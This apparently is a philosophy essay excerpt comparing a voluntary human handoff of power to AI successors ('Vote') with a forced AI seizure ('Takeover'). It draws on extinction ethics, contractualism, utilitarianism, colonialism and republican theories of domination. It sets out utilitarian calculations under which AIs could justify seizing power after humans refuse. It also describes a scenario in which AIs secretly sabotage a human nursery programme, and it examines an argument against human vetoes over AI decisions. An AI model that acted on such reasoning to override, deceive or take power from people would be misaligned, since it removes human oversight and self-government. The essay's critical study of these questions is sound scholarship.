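Bentham's Bulldog supports this with a rough comparison of three futures. In an optimal world, decision-makers pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a fair bargain among reasonable values. For example, if 50% of humans would on reflection accept one theory, 30% another and 20% a third, the AIs do what a parliament with seats in those proportions would do. In an unguided world, no particular moral theory guides decisions, much as now. The author guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an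 optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise, or less than a hundredth of the optimal value. The author leaves much of the defence of these figures to later pieces, but they explain why the author thinks so much depends on who decides.

The essay then considers the worry that humans would lose their say. One reply is that AIs who reason better than we do about morality would notice if disenfranchising humans were wrong, and would act accordingly. Another is that disenfranchising humans may not be very wrong, since we already leave most decisions to elected representatives, don't let children vote, and don't poll people who know nothing about cancer on which treatments to develop. The author finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. The essay also suggests a division of resources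 that would leave humans in charge nearby.

The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can replace their representatives at the next election. The author would like an early handoff to include a legal process for humans to take power back. As long as that process worked, humans would have delegated control without giving it up.

The most ambitious reply comes from Bentham's Bulldog, who expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, since people could produce them in enormous numbers if such minds are possible at all. Keeping power in human hands would then disenfranchise almost everyone. If digital minds had ordinary political rights, they would come to make nearly all decisions by outnumbering us, which Bentham's Bulldog regards as a continuation of the liberal tradition.

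That reply is strong once the digital minds exist. It would be hard to tell a trillion thinking, feeling citizens that they may never vote because they run on chips. But not creating a mind doesn't disenfranchise it, so the size of the digital electorate depends partly on whether humans first decide, or fail to decide, whether to create it. A commenter on the essay warned that companies or states could mass-produce digital minds to vote in their makers' interests. The author answered that AIs under such influence would not be smart and virtuous, and so would not qualify. The commenter replied that the makers could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had the vote, and then take control of them. The author's conditions for a handoff would have to exclude that possibility too.

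The essay's last reply weighs the two sides. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns against taking the number literally. Even a much smaller ratio would mean that a handoff benefits at least billions of beings for every human who loses a say. The author argues that disenfranchising one person would have been worth it if it could have prevented a war that wiped out a continent.

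### Could the same argument justify a takeover?

The weighing is easy to write down. Suppose that for each human who loses a say, *N* digital minds gain, that each gains an amount *b*, and that losing the say costs the human *c*. The handoff is worthwhile if

*N* × *b* > *c*.

If *N* is a billion, *c* has to be at least a billion times as large as *b* for humans to have good reason to keep control. Now suppose that the AIs seize power, which adds a further harm *f* to each human, for the fear, the defeat and the insult. Takeover is better than leaving humans in charge if

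*N* × *b* > *c* + *f*.

Nobody dies in Takeover, so *f* is probably not billions of times larger than what a digital mind stands to gain. If the calculation favors Vote over no handover, it almost certainly favors Takeover over no handover as well. Vote is still better than Takeover by *f*, so a utilitarian AI would have a reason to ask first. But if we said no, the AI would be choosing between Takeover and no handover, and the calculation would favor Takeover.

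Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend this, and instead proposes careful tests before any handoff and imagines humans granting power through law. But could the author object to Takeover in principle, given the rest of the essay?

The tests would help in practice, because they are meant to identify AIs that behave well even when they have the opportunity to misbehave, and an AI that overthrows governments has failed them. A utilitarian can add that a rule permitting AIs to seize power whenever they judge themselves the better rulers is terrible, because bad and mistaken AIs would follow it too. These are good reasons to oppose every takeover we are likely to face. But they are reasons to doubt that the AIs are good, so they do not apply in Takeover, where the successors are stipulated to rule as well as the ones in Vote.

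The author might repeat the earlier reply that wise AIs would know if disenfranchising people were wrong, and perhaps they would refuse to take power by force for that reason. This could be true, but their reason could not be that force leads to a worse world, because in this case it does not. They would have to have discovered that humans are entitled to a say, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that participation is only a means to good decisions. Another commenter worried that if reflective AIs instead concluded that human values were wrong, they would have an incentive to take control with or without our consent.

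Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog makes the problem worse by opposing a human veto over AI decisions, comparing it to letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to resist the morally most important decisions. Whether to hand over power is an enormously important decision, so if human vetoes are a mistake on such questions, it is hard to see why this one should be an exception.

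The chess comparison assumes that only skill matters. A surgeon usually knows far more than the patient and may be right to recommend an operation, but is still not allowed to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Being better at deciding does not by itself give someone the authority to decide. Bentham's Bulldog makes the fair reply that patients decide about their own bodies, while voters decide about other people, and nobody has an inalienable right to make badly informed decisions that affect enormous numbers of others. So the surgery comparison supports our claim to control our own lives much more strongly than a claim to control distant galaxies or digital minds.

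The essay contains another argument that could stand in for consent. If someone is about to drink a liquid without knowing it's poisoned, and wouldn't want it if they knew, they have a reason not to drink it. Likewise, if we would support what the AIs propose once we had reflected properly, we have a reason to support it now. That may be so, but having a reason to agree is not the same as agreeing. We may warn the drinker, and perhaps knock the glass away in an emergency, but that doesn't give us the right to decide everything they eat and drink.

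### Taking humanity's side

According to all these arguments, we should compare humans and AIs from a neutral position and give the future to whichever does better. Some critics refuse to judge from that position. Shiller expected this objection but was not persuaded by it. He wrote that attachment to our own kind leads to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species.

Bernard Williams defended our attachment to human beings in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He distinguished mattering to the cosmos from mattering to us, and thought it enough that human beings matter to us. "It's a human being" therefore works as a reason for us, much as being a member of the family does. Williams thought racism was different because racists have seldom given skin colour as their whole reason, and have usually added false claims about intelligence or character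 to support it.

Williams tested this by imagining benevolent aliens who are fair-minded and far-sighted, know our history, and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. In a second version, the aliens are experienced at running peaceful societies and propose to manage ours, painlessly ridding us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams granted that we might join them because we could not beat them. But he thought something had gone wrong with a person who joined them on principle, and that we should ask such a person which side they were on.

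The aliens who want us gone resemble AIs in the replacement version of Takeover, and the alien managers resemble AIs in the control version. But Williams's aliens never ask for our consent, so our hostility to them might come from loyalty to our species or from resentment at having no choice. We can separate the two by imagining aliens who explain their view, offer to take over, and go home if we decline. Many people would still decline, but they would have much less reason to see accepting the offer as treason. If so, our hostility to Williams's aliens comes partly from their giving us no choice.

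Another critic of succession defends partiality with a parable. A man out walking meets someone who offers him a better forest, made of plastic plants and drones. He says he likes real plants and, when asked why, answers that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The other person promises artificial plants with more of each of these qualities and accuses him of depriving future generations. The walker is right to distrust the offer, because a list of what we value nearly always leaves something out, and a machine that maximised what was on the list could destroy the rest. This raises a difficulty for Shiller, whose successors are supposed to resemble us in every morally relevant way, because we would need to know which ways those are.

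A commenter objected that a plastic forest is just a worse forest, and described a better one, with trees as tall as redwoods, soil and ponds full of life, peaches and walnuts to pick, glowing mushrooms to see by at night, and bears that never attack anyone. He would be delighted to have this forest somewhere but would not replace every forest with it, because variety is valuable too. So the parable is a reason to be cautious about claims that something is better, but it doesn't rule out that something could be. It is less relevant to the four cases, which assume that the successors are as good as their admirers think.

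The same critic recommends "territoriality", which means that people may protect themselves, own their slice of the universe, and have goals without justifying them objectively. They and their descendants may go on living and holding power even if somebody proves another arrangement would be better. This is attractive because most of us don't think we need to earn our continued existence in a competition. But a commenter pointed out that anybody can use the same permission. The founders of AI companies could be territorial about their businesses and ignore the critic's arguments, and AIs could be territorial about everything they can reach and take it all, whatever humans say is best.

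Someone might reply that owning a slice doesn't entitle its owner to take other people's. That reply works against Takeover, but it adds to territoriality a rule that nobody may take what others hold without their agreement. The rule binds humans and AIs alike, regardless of which is better or whose side we are on. It also covers less than the critic wants, because AIs could displace us gradually without violating anyone's property rights, as the commenter noted, and distant galaxies belong to nobody yet.

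Partiality without such a rule does not distinguish Vote from Takeover, and neither do the arguments from value. If AIs deserve the future because they are better, they deserve it in both cases. Partiality to humans counts against both, so a person who votes yes in Vote is as disloyal as one who helps the AIs in Takeover. Loyalty to humanity can distinguish the cases only if it extends to what people decide together. Someone with that loyalty could campaign against the successors for years, lose the vote, and accept the result, as a patriot may accept a referendum that merges their country with its neighbour.

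## How theories of human extinction judge chosen and forced endings

In the replacement versions of Vote and Takeover, humans eventually die out, whereas citizens who vote to merge their country with its neighbour survive the merger. Philosophers have long argued about whether human extinction would be bad in itself, mostly without considering successors, and their theories differ on how much it matters whether people choose it.

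Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards, when nobody is left. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, since a person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing. Vote and Takeover differ in how humanity goes extinct, but they end in the same condition, with the same successors in our place.

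On equivalence views, only Going Extinct can be bad, so if nobody suffers or dies early against their will, extinction is not bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad too. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than humanity continuing, although most people who hold these views condemn mass killing as a means to it. Unlike people who want a superior successor, these pro-extinctionists think the absence of humans is itself an improvement.

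Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all later generations from existing. An equivalence theorist would consider the last 1% of deaths about as bad as any other 1%. A pro-extinctionist would be horrified by the killing but would still think the world better with nobody left.

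### Can people who are never born complain?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause living people pain or early death.
- It would cause them various psychological traumas.

She assesses these reasons using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people may object to a principle only because of its effects on individuals. They may not appeal to impersonal values, such as the value of symphonies existing, so the loss of civilisation does not count as a reason. The first reason does not count either, because a principle that lets us not create somebody does not harm that person, who never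 exists. In her view, a person must exist to have interests, and existence is not itself one of those interests.

That leaves pain, early death and trauma, which living people can complain about. She concludes that if a principle permitting extinction had no involuntary bad effects on living people, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

People in Vote may well be sad when the last school closes, but they accepted this when they agreed. In Takeover, people who want children cannot have them, and everyone lives with the fear and defeat of being conquered. Any of them could reject a principle that lets AIs do this. Under contractualism, Vote is therefore permissible and Takeover is wrong.

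Contractualism gives the same verdicts if the successors feel nothing. If everyone freely agreed to leave the Earth to machines with no inner life, nobody would have a complaint, even though the result might be a terrible waste. If the successors do feel, they can complain too, since they already exist when the choice is made. They could reasonably reject a principle that kept them as servants forever, but it is harder to see how they could insist that humans stop having children if there is room for both.

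Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that a contractualist can take the interests of the unborn into account after all. They point out that Finneron-Burns considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, and not their interest in receiving benefits. In his last paper, Parfit argued that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. We can call it good by looking only at the person's life, without comparing that life to a state in which there is no person, as we would have to do to call it better. So if we could create somebody with a good life and don't, we have not made things worse for them, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for them. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, that failure could be a ground for rejecting the principle we acted on.

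One objection is that almost everything we do would then be wrong, since nearly every act prevents some possible person from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that possible people may have weaker claims than people who exist anyway, so a couple's wish to stay childless could outweigh a possible child's claim to be born. They concede that their arguments would not force a contractualist who disagrees to change their mind.

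Their reply is a good objection to an ending that leaves the Earth empty or controlled by unfeeling machines, but it is much weaker when the successors are valuable. If a possible child has a claim to exist, so does a possible digital mind, and a replacement satisfies the digital mind's claim instead of the child's. If there are as many digital minds as there would have been humans, and their lives are as good, the two sets of claims cancel out, and the judgment again depends on what happens to living people.

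### Glover's infertility pill

A person can also take the unborn seriously and still agree with Finneron-Burns about extinction. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) discusses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's version, people now alive have a well-being of 10 each if they take the pill and 8 each if many of them refuse it. If they take it, the many future people who would have had 10 each never exist.

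The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He thinks taking the pill makes things worse, even though every living person gains, and that the explanation must refer to the people who miss out on good lives. He argues by parity that if knowing a child would be miserable counts against having the child, knowing the child would be happy should count in favour.

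Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter. Unlike him, she also believes that existing can make a person better off than never existing. But she thinks a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world at some time. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, while the happy child's loss from never being born does not, because he never exists in the world where it occurs. Roberts compares this with what we expect of parents, who do not have to have children but should treat them well if they do.

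The way we assess road safety may support Roberts. The economist and philosopher John Broome observed that when we work out the benefits of a safer road, we count the people it saves but ignore all the descendants they will have. If future happiness counted fully, the descendants would matter far more. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we ignore them because we know so little about how their lives will go. When we do know something, as with genetic screening for a disability, we readily take future lives into account. This weakens the support that road safety gives Roberts, but the screening case does not refute her, because she can count how well people's lives go once they exist while denying that we had to create them.

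If Roberts is right, we should not count humans who are never born against replacement, or digital minds who are never built in its favour. This greatly weakens Shiller's argument that we should make way for happier artificial creatures. The comparison then depends on how living people fare, so a voluntary replacement is no worse than carrying on, but a forced one is worse because it harms them.

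### Sidgwick on a universal refusal to have children

Someone who thinks we should add up everyone's well-being would judge the pill very differently. Suppose *n* people are alive now and *m* more would be born later. The total is 8*n* + 10*m* without the pill and 10*n* with it, so the pill lowers the total whenever *m* is more than a fifth of *n*. On this view, because there could be trillions of future people, the pill would be a catastrophe even if everyone took it gladly.

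The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) drew the same conclusion about celibacy in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, even if everyone refused freely. He thought individuals may stay single if it makes them happiest, because they can rely on other people to keep up the population. In Vote, nobody can use that excuse, since they all know that everyone else is giving up children too.

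Sidgwick's claim that the refusal would be such a crime rests on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If we died out and left the world to sheep, the best kind of happiness would disappear, but it would survive if we left the world to AIs whose happiness was at least as good as ours. Suppose that *m* digital minds with a well-being of 10 each take the place of the *m* missing humans. The total is then 10*n* + 10*m*, which is 2*n* more than if people had refused the pill, so what Sidgwick called the greatest of crimes would be an improvement.

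If AIs force the pill on everyone, we have to subtract something for each of the *n* living people, which makes Takeover worse than Vote. But if *m* is enormous and the successors are even slightly happier than future humans would have been, Takeover is still much better than no replacement.

If the successors feel nothing, they add no wellbeing to the total, so Vote is again a catastrophe. Takeover is slightly worse because it also distresses the people alive at the time. A utilitarian of this kind would therefore prefer happy AIs seizing the Earth to humanity voting unanimously to leave it to unfeeling ones.

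Besides the happiness that extinction might prevent, some further-loss theorists care about what Bruce Tonn calls humanity's unfinished business, such as science, art and progress towards a just world. AI successors could continue this work. Even successors without feelings might finish physics, but it is hard to see the point of a just society in which nobody can be treated well or badly.

Others think humanity itself has value, beyond the happiness of the people in it. The philosopher Johann Frick calls this "final value", or value for its own sake. He points to our capacities for language, rational thought, morality and art, and to our sense of history. But AIs could have all of these, so Frick's reasons count against replacement only if it also matters that humans are the ones who have them. Finneron-Burns takes a position of this sort when she says it would be no better for intelligent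 life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against counting any value of humanity itself on top of the welfare of future lives. If that is right, valuable successors can make up for all of the further loss.

If humanity has a value that no successor can supply, replacement destroys it in both Vote and Takeover. A town may have every right to demolish its cathedral by vote, but the cathedral will be just as lost as if an invader had demolished it.

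### People who would welcome extinction

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He also thinks it would be better if humanity died out by having no more children. His best-known argument is that never existing has an advantage over existing. Someone who exists has pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would have been good, but the absence of pleasure would not have been bad, because nobody would have been deprived of it.

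Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which somebody kills everyone, from dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the living die in the ordinary way. He accepts only the latter. This distinction differs from the one between forced and chosen endings. In the replacement version of Takeover, the AIs kill nobody and humanity dies out through a lack of births, but people never agreed to it. To condemn this version of Takeover, a follower of Benatar needs some objection other than killing, such as that it violates people's right to decide whether to have children.

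The philosopher Matti Häyry, who calls himself a voluntary human extinctionist, imagines a red button that would make human life disappear at once and a blue button that would make everyone permanently infertile, as the AIs do in Takeover. He would probably press the red button if it existed, though he would not encourage anyone to invent it. He would not press the blue one because the last generation would live on and suffer for nothing, a reason that has little to do with consent.

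But Häyry also believes that other beings have their own directions in life and that it is unkind to impose on them. He concludes that he should not advocate involuntary extinction, and he admits that pressing the red button is hard to justify if he takes this seriously. His objection to imposing is the part of his view that distinguishes Vote from Takeover, and it applies whether or not extinction is good.

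Benatar is concerned with the suffering of all sentient beings, not only humans. On his view, existing would harm digital minds however well they lived, unless they could be designed never to feel pain, so successors that feel nothing would be preferable. Häyry similarly thinks a virtual continuation of humanity might be acceptable if it were not sentient. Both therefore rank non-sentient successors above sentient ones, the reverse of Sidgwick's order.

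Knutsson (2022) avoids the complication by considering only extinction without replacement. He discusses what people may do if they think extinction would be less bad than continued existence, though not necessarily good. Their reasons might include the horrors some humans suffer and the harm humans do to other beings. Those reasons support replacement only if the successors will suffer less and do less harm, as they do in the four cases. Knutsson defends ordinary methods, such as publishing books, advising officials and arguing about budgets, all of which people could use in the debate before Vote. He does not discuss killing everyone or forced sterilisation.

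### What the theories leave unexplained

The table compares four of these views. "Unfeeling" successors are AIs for which nothing can go well or badly.

| View | Vote, valuable successors | Takeover, valuable successors | Vote, unfeeling successors | Takeover, unfeeling successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractualism, without claims for the unborn | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs living people | Wrongs nobody | Wrongs living people |
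| Utilitarianism that adds up well-being | At least as good as carrying on | Slightly less good than Vote | Catastrophe | Slightly worse catastrophe |
| Humanity has a value nothing can replace | Serious loss | Serious loss, and wrongs living people | Serious loss | Serious loss, and wrongs living people |
| Existence is always a harm | Harms the successors | Harms the successors and living people | Better than carrying on | Better than carrying on, but forced |

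On equivalence views, such as this form of contractualism, how bad human extinction is depends almost entirely on how it happens, whereas on the utilitarian version of the further-loss view it depends very little on that and almost entirely on what the successors are like. People who disagree about whether Takeover by valuable successors is terrible may therefore agree on all the facts and differ only about whether Being Extinct matters.

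Yet many people would consider that takeover a loss for humanity, beyond the fear it causes and the children it prevents. To test whether either family of theories can explain why, we can imagine a case without those harms. Suppose couples already choose to have so few children that humanity is slowly dying out. People everywhere vote to reverse the decline by creating children in artificial wombs and raising them in public nurseries. AIs secretly make sure the programme never works, but leave every couple free to have as many children as they like. The last humans die in comfortable old age, believing they were unlucky, and valuable successors inherit the Earth.

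Nobody has died early, and no couple has gone without a child they wanted. People are disappointed, but no more than if the programme had failed by accident. A contractualist can object to the deception, but that objection would also apply to many smaller deceptions. A utilitarian sees no loss, because the successors are as happy as the humans would have been. Someone who thinks humanity is irreplaceable sees a loss, but would see the same one if people had voted to die out.

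None of these theories explains why it should matter that the AIs overruled people's decision to continue. If it does matter, then either governing their own future has value for people apart from how well that future goes, or an ending they did not choose makes earlier human lives less valuable.

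## Whether deciding for ourselves has value of its own

If AIs secretly sabotaged a public nursery programme but left every couple free to have children, they would cause none of the harms that the main theories of extinction count. Someone who still thinks something has gone wrong could mean that the world is worse because people have lost authorship of their own future, that the AIs have wronged people by violating a right to decide, or that the AIs dominated people, who lived at the mercy of beings able to overrule them at will.

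A violent takeover usually makes the world worse, wrongs people, and puts them under another's power, so these claims are easy to confuse. But an earthquake makes the world worse without wronging anyone, a thief wrongs his victim even if he spends the money better than the victim would have, and a slave is under his master's power even if the master never gives an order.

### The benevolent colonial ruler

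Philosophers of colonialism use a test case that closely resembles the control version of Takeover. Real colonial regimes murdered, tortured and enslaved people, which would have been wrong outside colonialism too. To find out whether anything else was wrong with these regimes, Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, considers a colonial power that commits no such crimes and governs as well as apologists claimed real ones did. He thinks its rule would be less bad than actual colonial rule but still wrong, just as slavery is wrong however benevolent the master.

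Some colonial reformers hoped to create a regime like this. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the political theorist Stilz (2015) asks why decolonisation was morally required. She describes campaigners who opposed forced labour and lynching in the colonies without questioning colonial rule itself, and the mandates that the League of Nations set up in 1919 to make colonial powers govern in their subjects' interests. If the reformers had succeeded, someone who judges a government only by how well it protects people's rights would have had no reason to prefer independence. But Stilz expects most people to think the colonised would still have had a complaint.

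Stilz also imagines that France had overthrown Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given Libyans the same vote as everyone else in France. She believes Libyans would still have a claim to their own country. A referendum across both countries would not remove that claim if French voters supplied the majority, because Libya would have had no separate say. By the same reasoning, if digital minds came to govern by outnumbering us, as the handoff essay predicts, having equal votes in the combined electorate would not mean we had consented.

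The philosopher Laura Valentini argues that colonialism was wrong only because of the crimes colonisers typically committed, although Renzo notes that she grants the opposite view is intuitively plausible. Our intuitions about benevolent rulers may also be unreliable, because rulers have so often called themselves benevolent while robbing their subjects that it is hard to imagine one who really is. It is also hard to imagine a benevolent AI that seizes power. The case of the benevolent ruler is therefore decent evidence that being ruled well is not enough, but it needs an explanation of what is missing.

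### Losing authorship

Stilz's explanation is that people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them. A state depends on millions of people obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials. If most of them do so willingly, they can regard the state as something they have created together, which gives it a value for them beyond the services it provides. A tourist in Brazil needs some legal system, but it would matter little to her if Argentina annexed the country. It would matter a great deal to a Brazilian who cares about the shared project, even if Argentine law were just as good.

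Stilz gives a smaller example from her own workplace. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their joint decision, even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted. In that case, her complaint can't be about the result.

If this is what people lose in Takeover, the size of the loss depends on how they feel about governing themselves. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to his state to a relationship with a life insurance company. A person with that attitude would lose nothing if an equally good government replaced their own. Stilz thinks most people feel differently, because they would protest strongly if a benevolent foreign power annexed them.

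People may also recover from the loss. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. But when Hawaiians later voted on statehood, 93% were in favour. Stilz concludes that by then any reason to restore independence had lapsed. People living under AI rulers might likewise come to support them, and she would count that support if it did not result from fear or indoctrination and people were free to dissent.

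But this probably would not make them authors again. Stilz counts citizens as makers of their state because it could not function without them. AI successors might not need anybody's taxes, labour or votes, and then people could approve of the government only as fans approve of a football team. If the successors replaced humans altogether, nobody would be left to give even that approval.

### Violating a right

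In *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, Altman and Wellman defend a group right to self-determination that does not reduce to the separate rights of the group's members. They illustrate how such a right works with two parents, Jane and Jack, whose neighbours know much more about education and would make better decisions about the couple's children. The neighbours still may not overrule the parents, and they should not decide whether to interfere by weighing the children's better schooling against the parents' wishes. According to Altman and Wellman, all that counts is that interfering would wrong Jane and Jack.

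They think we should treat a legitimate state's decisions the same way. They also believe that only individual lives ultimately matter, so they say that whoever overrides such a decision wrongs the state's members rather than the state itself. Renzo explains how this can be true even of members who disliked the decision. If an outsider forced him and his wife to raise their children exactly as he prefers, the outsider would still wrong him, because he has an interest in the two of them deciding together. Many people in Takeover may have wanted AI successors all along, but the AIs still wrong them by ending the argument they were having with everybody else.

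The right that Altman and Wellman defend has limits. Jane and Jack would lose their protection if they neglected their children, and a state has the right only if it adequately protects human rights at home and respects them abroad. Altman and Wellman hold that most existing states have no right against armed intervention. AIs that overthrew a government to stop it from enslaving people would therefore not violate this right. A superintelligence might also consider the rest of us negligent, given our nuclear weapons. But neglect justifies only the interference needed to protect the victims, so an AI could cite it as a reason to disarm us and would need some other argument for ruling us permanently.

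### Which decisions are ours to make

A right to govern our own affairs covers less than the whole future. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, separates the two fears he discusses in his reply to Hanson, that AIs will violate people's rights and that their values will steer the future. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips.)

To isolate the fear about steering, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans whose hobby is making paperclips. They are kind, honest and scrupulously law-abiding, but also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, so through fair dealing they gradually become the most powerful group on Earth. Nobody loses their home or their rights, and people who prefer other things can pursue them in what he calls very ample backyards, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

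Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if paperclip makers took the distant galaxies. He also thinks it would be very different from an invasion, and more like one country reaching uninhabited land before another, because those galaxies are not ours in any meaningful sense. If the valuable successors of the four cases took them instead, there would be no waste. Successors who settled the galaxy and left humans to run the Earth would violate no boundary, even if they never asked us. Takeover does violate boundaries, because the AIs overthrow governments and, in the version where they replace humans, also decide who may have children.

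Carlsmith defends boundaries partly on the grounds of what he calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. In a lecture on his essay series, he gives the example of a neighbour with a worthless hobby, who might be much happier doing something else, but that doesn't entitle anyone to rearrange his backyard. *Being nicer than Clippy* applies this to someone who wakes up with great power among peaceful aliens that never suffer and spend everything they have on paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this person should mostly leave the aliens alone, despite caring far more about joy than about paperclips. A wise AI might likewise see human civilisation as a poor use of matter that nevertheless belongs to someone.

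Respect for boundaries has exceptions. Nobody may torture children, even at home, and Carlsmith accepts that preventing serious suffering can justify crossing a boundary. AIs could therefore cite animal suffering as grounds for closing our factory farms. He also says we have no settled account of when something comes to belong to someone, or of how much the powerful may tax, and he doubts that most agents would arrive at an ethic of respecting boundaries by reasoning alone. This ethic also restricts humans. Carlsmith thinks that AIs with moral status who already share the world with us should plausibly have influence over it too, and that having different values is not enough to exclude them. So a right to self-determination gives digital minds, as well as humans, a claim to govern themselves.

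### Living at another's mercy

The idea of domination comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome and is not tied to any modern party. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit described a Roman image of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The Romans did not consider him free, because he could act as he wished only as long as his master allowed it.

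*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's definition of domination to AI. Under this definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Pettit gives an example in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but decides at election time not to. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission.

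Good successors can therefore dominate people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary, and they may not understand the ruler's reasoning well enough to do so. Rost doubts that better institutions could solve this problem and thinks it needs new moral theory.

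The same reasoning raises a problem for Vote, in which the AIs would respect a refusal. If the AIs are already strong enough to ignore a refusal, people can refuse only with the AIs' permission, like the worker whose employer lets him speak. People are undominated when they vote only if they can still enforce the result.

A person can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that another party could have interfered in their basic liberties was not fully free at the time. He could therefore say that the AIs dominated the people in the nursery case, even though those people never find out what the AIs did. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects instead to subordination, meaning an inferior place in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, subordination requires that the people involved register the difference in power in some way and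 that they all be natural persons. Neither condition seems to hold in the nursery case, so Kolodny would have to object to it on other grounds, though he accepts that being subject to an "alien power" may be objectionable.

Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms, as well as laws, can sometimes restrain the powerful. Norms work from outside, through other people's disapproval, so an AI's good character would not be the same kind of restraint. Humans may also have no way to make their disapproval matter to a superintelligence. They would have some control over the AI if they could inspect and correct its aims, but otherwise they would depend on its will, even if its will were excellent.

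### What lost choice could outweigh

A simple calculation shows how much depends on which of these losses is at stake. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure these values. Let *S* be the value of the future under successors people have chosen, and *F* its value under successors who seize power, before subtracting anything for the lost choice.

If losing the choice subtracts a fixed amount, *c*, the forced successors are preferable when *F* − *c* > *S*. If it instead removes a share, *d*, of the value of everything that follows, they are preferable when (1 − *d*) × *F* > *S*, so *F* must be more than 1/(1 − *d*) times *S*. If people have a right to decide that is not weighed against outcomes, using force is impermissible however large *F* is. The table uses 10 for *c* and 10% for *d*.

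| Value of the chosen successors | Forced successors must exceed, if the loss is fixed | Forced successors must exceed, if the loss is a share | If choice is a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | about 111 | No value is enough |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | about 11,111 | No value is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | about 1,111,111 | No value is enough |

A fixed loss is 10% of the total in the first row and 0.001% in the last, so it stops mattering once the successors are valuable enough. If the loss is instead a share *d* of the total, it stays the same proportion however valuable they are. To make up for the loss, the forced successors would have to be worth twice as much as the chosen ones if *d* is 50%, and ten times as much if *d* is 90%.

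As with the handoff essay's argument from numbers, the harder comparison comes after humans refuse, when the AIs must choose between seizing power and leaving humans in charge. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 and one under the successors is worth 1,000. Taking over then produces the better result unless *d* is more than 90%. If the successors' future is worth a million times as much as ours, *d* has to be more than 99.9999%. Even a large *d* is therefore little protection against AIs that decide by total value and place a high enough value on the future they would create.

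It is also hard to see why the loss should be a share of the future's value. Only the humans whom the AIs overrule lose authorship, and their number is limited. For the loss to grow with the successors' civilisation, the lives of digital minds born a million years later would have to be worth less because of how their predecessors came to power. We do not think this about humans. As Stilz points out, nearly every existing state owes some of its territory to conquest, and France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century. Nobody thinks a happy childhood in Toulouse is worth 10% less as a result. Lost authorship is more plausibly a fixed loss, and domination is an evil that continues for as long as humans live under the successors' power, so neither increases with the number of happy digital minds.

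So if choice is to protect people against much better successors, it has to be a right. But many people who believe in rights allow exceptions to prevent a disaster, and Bentham's Bulldog's example of disenfranchising one person to save a continent draws on that idea. If there is such an exception, large enough numbers would override the right. A defender of the right can answer that people on the continent would die, whereas no one dies if humans decline to make way for a larger population of digital minds. This is a good answer if those minds do not yet exist. It is weaker if they already exist and humans are keeping them in misery, but then humans would only need to free them.

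### Is self-government only a means to good decisions?

Someone might accept this arithmetic but deny that losing self-government is a loss to count in it. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that self-government is valuable only for the good decisions it tends to produce. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because he thought no identifiable group had the knowledge and virtue for it. Rost observes that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. In the four cases, the successors are also assumed to have the virtue.

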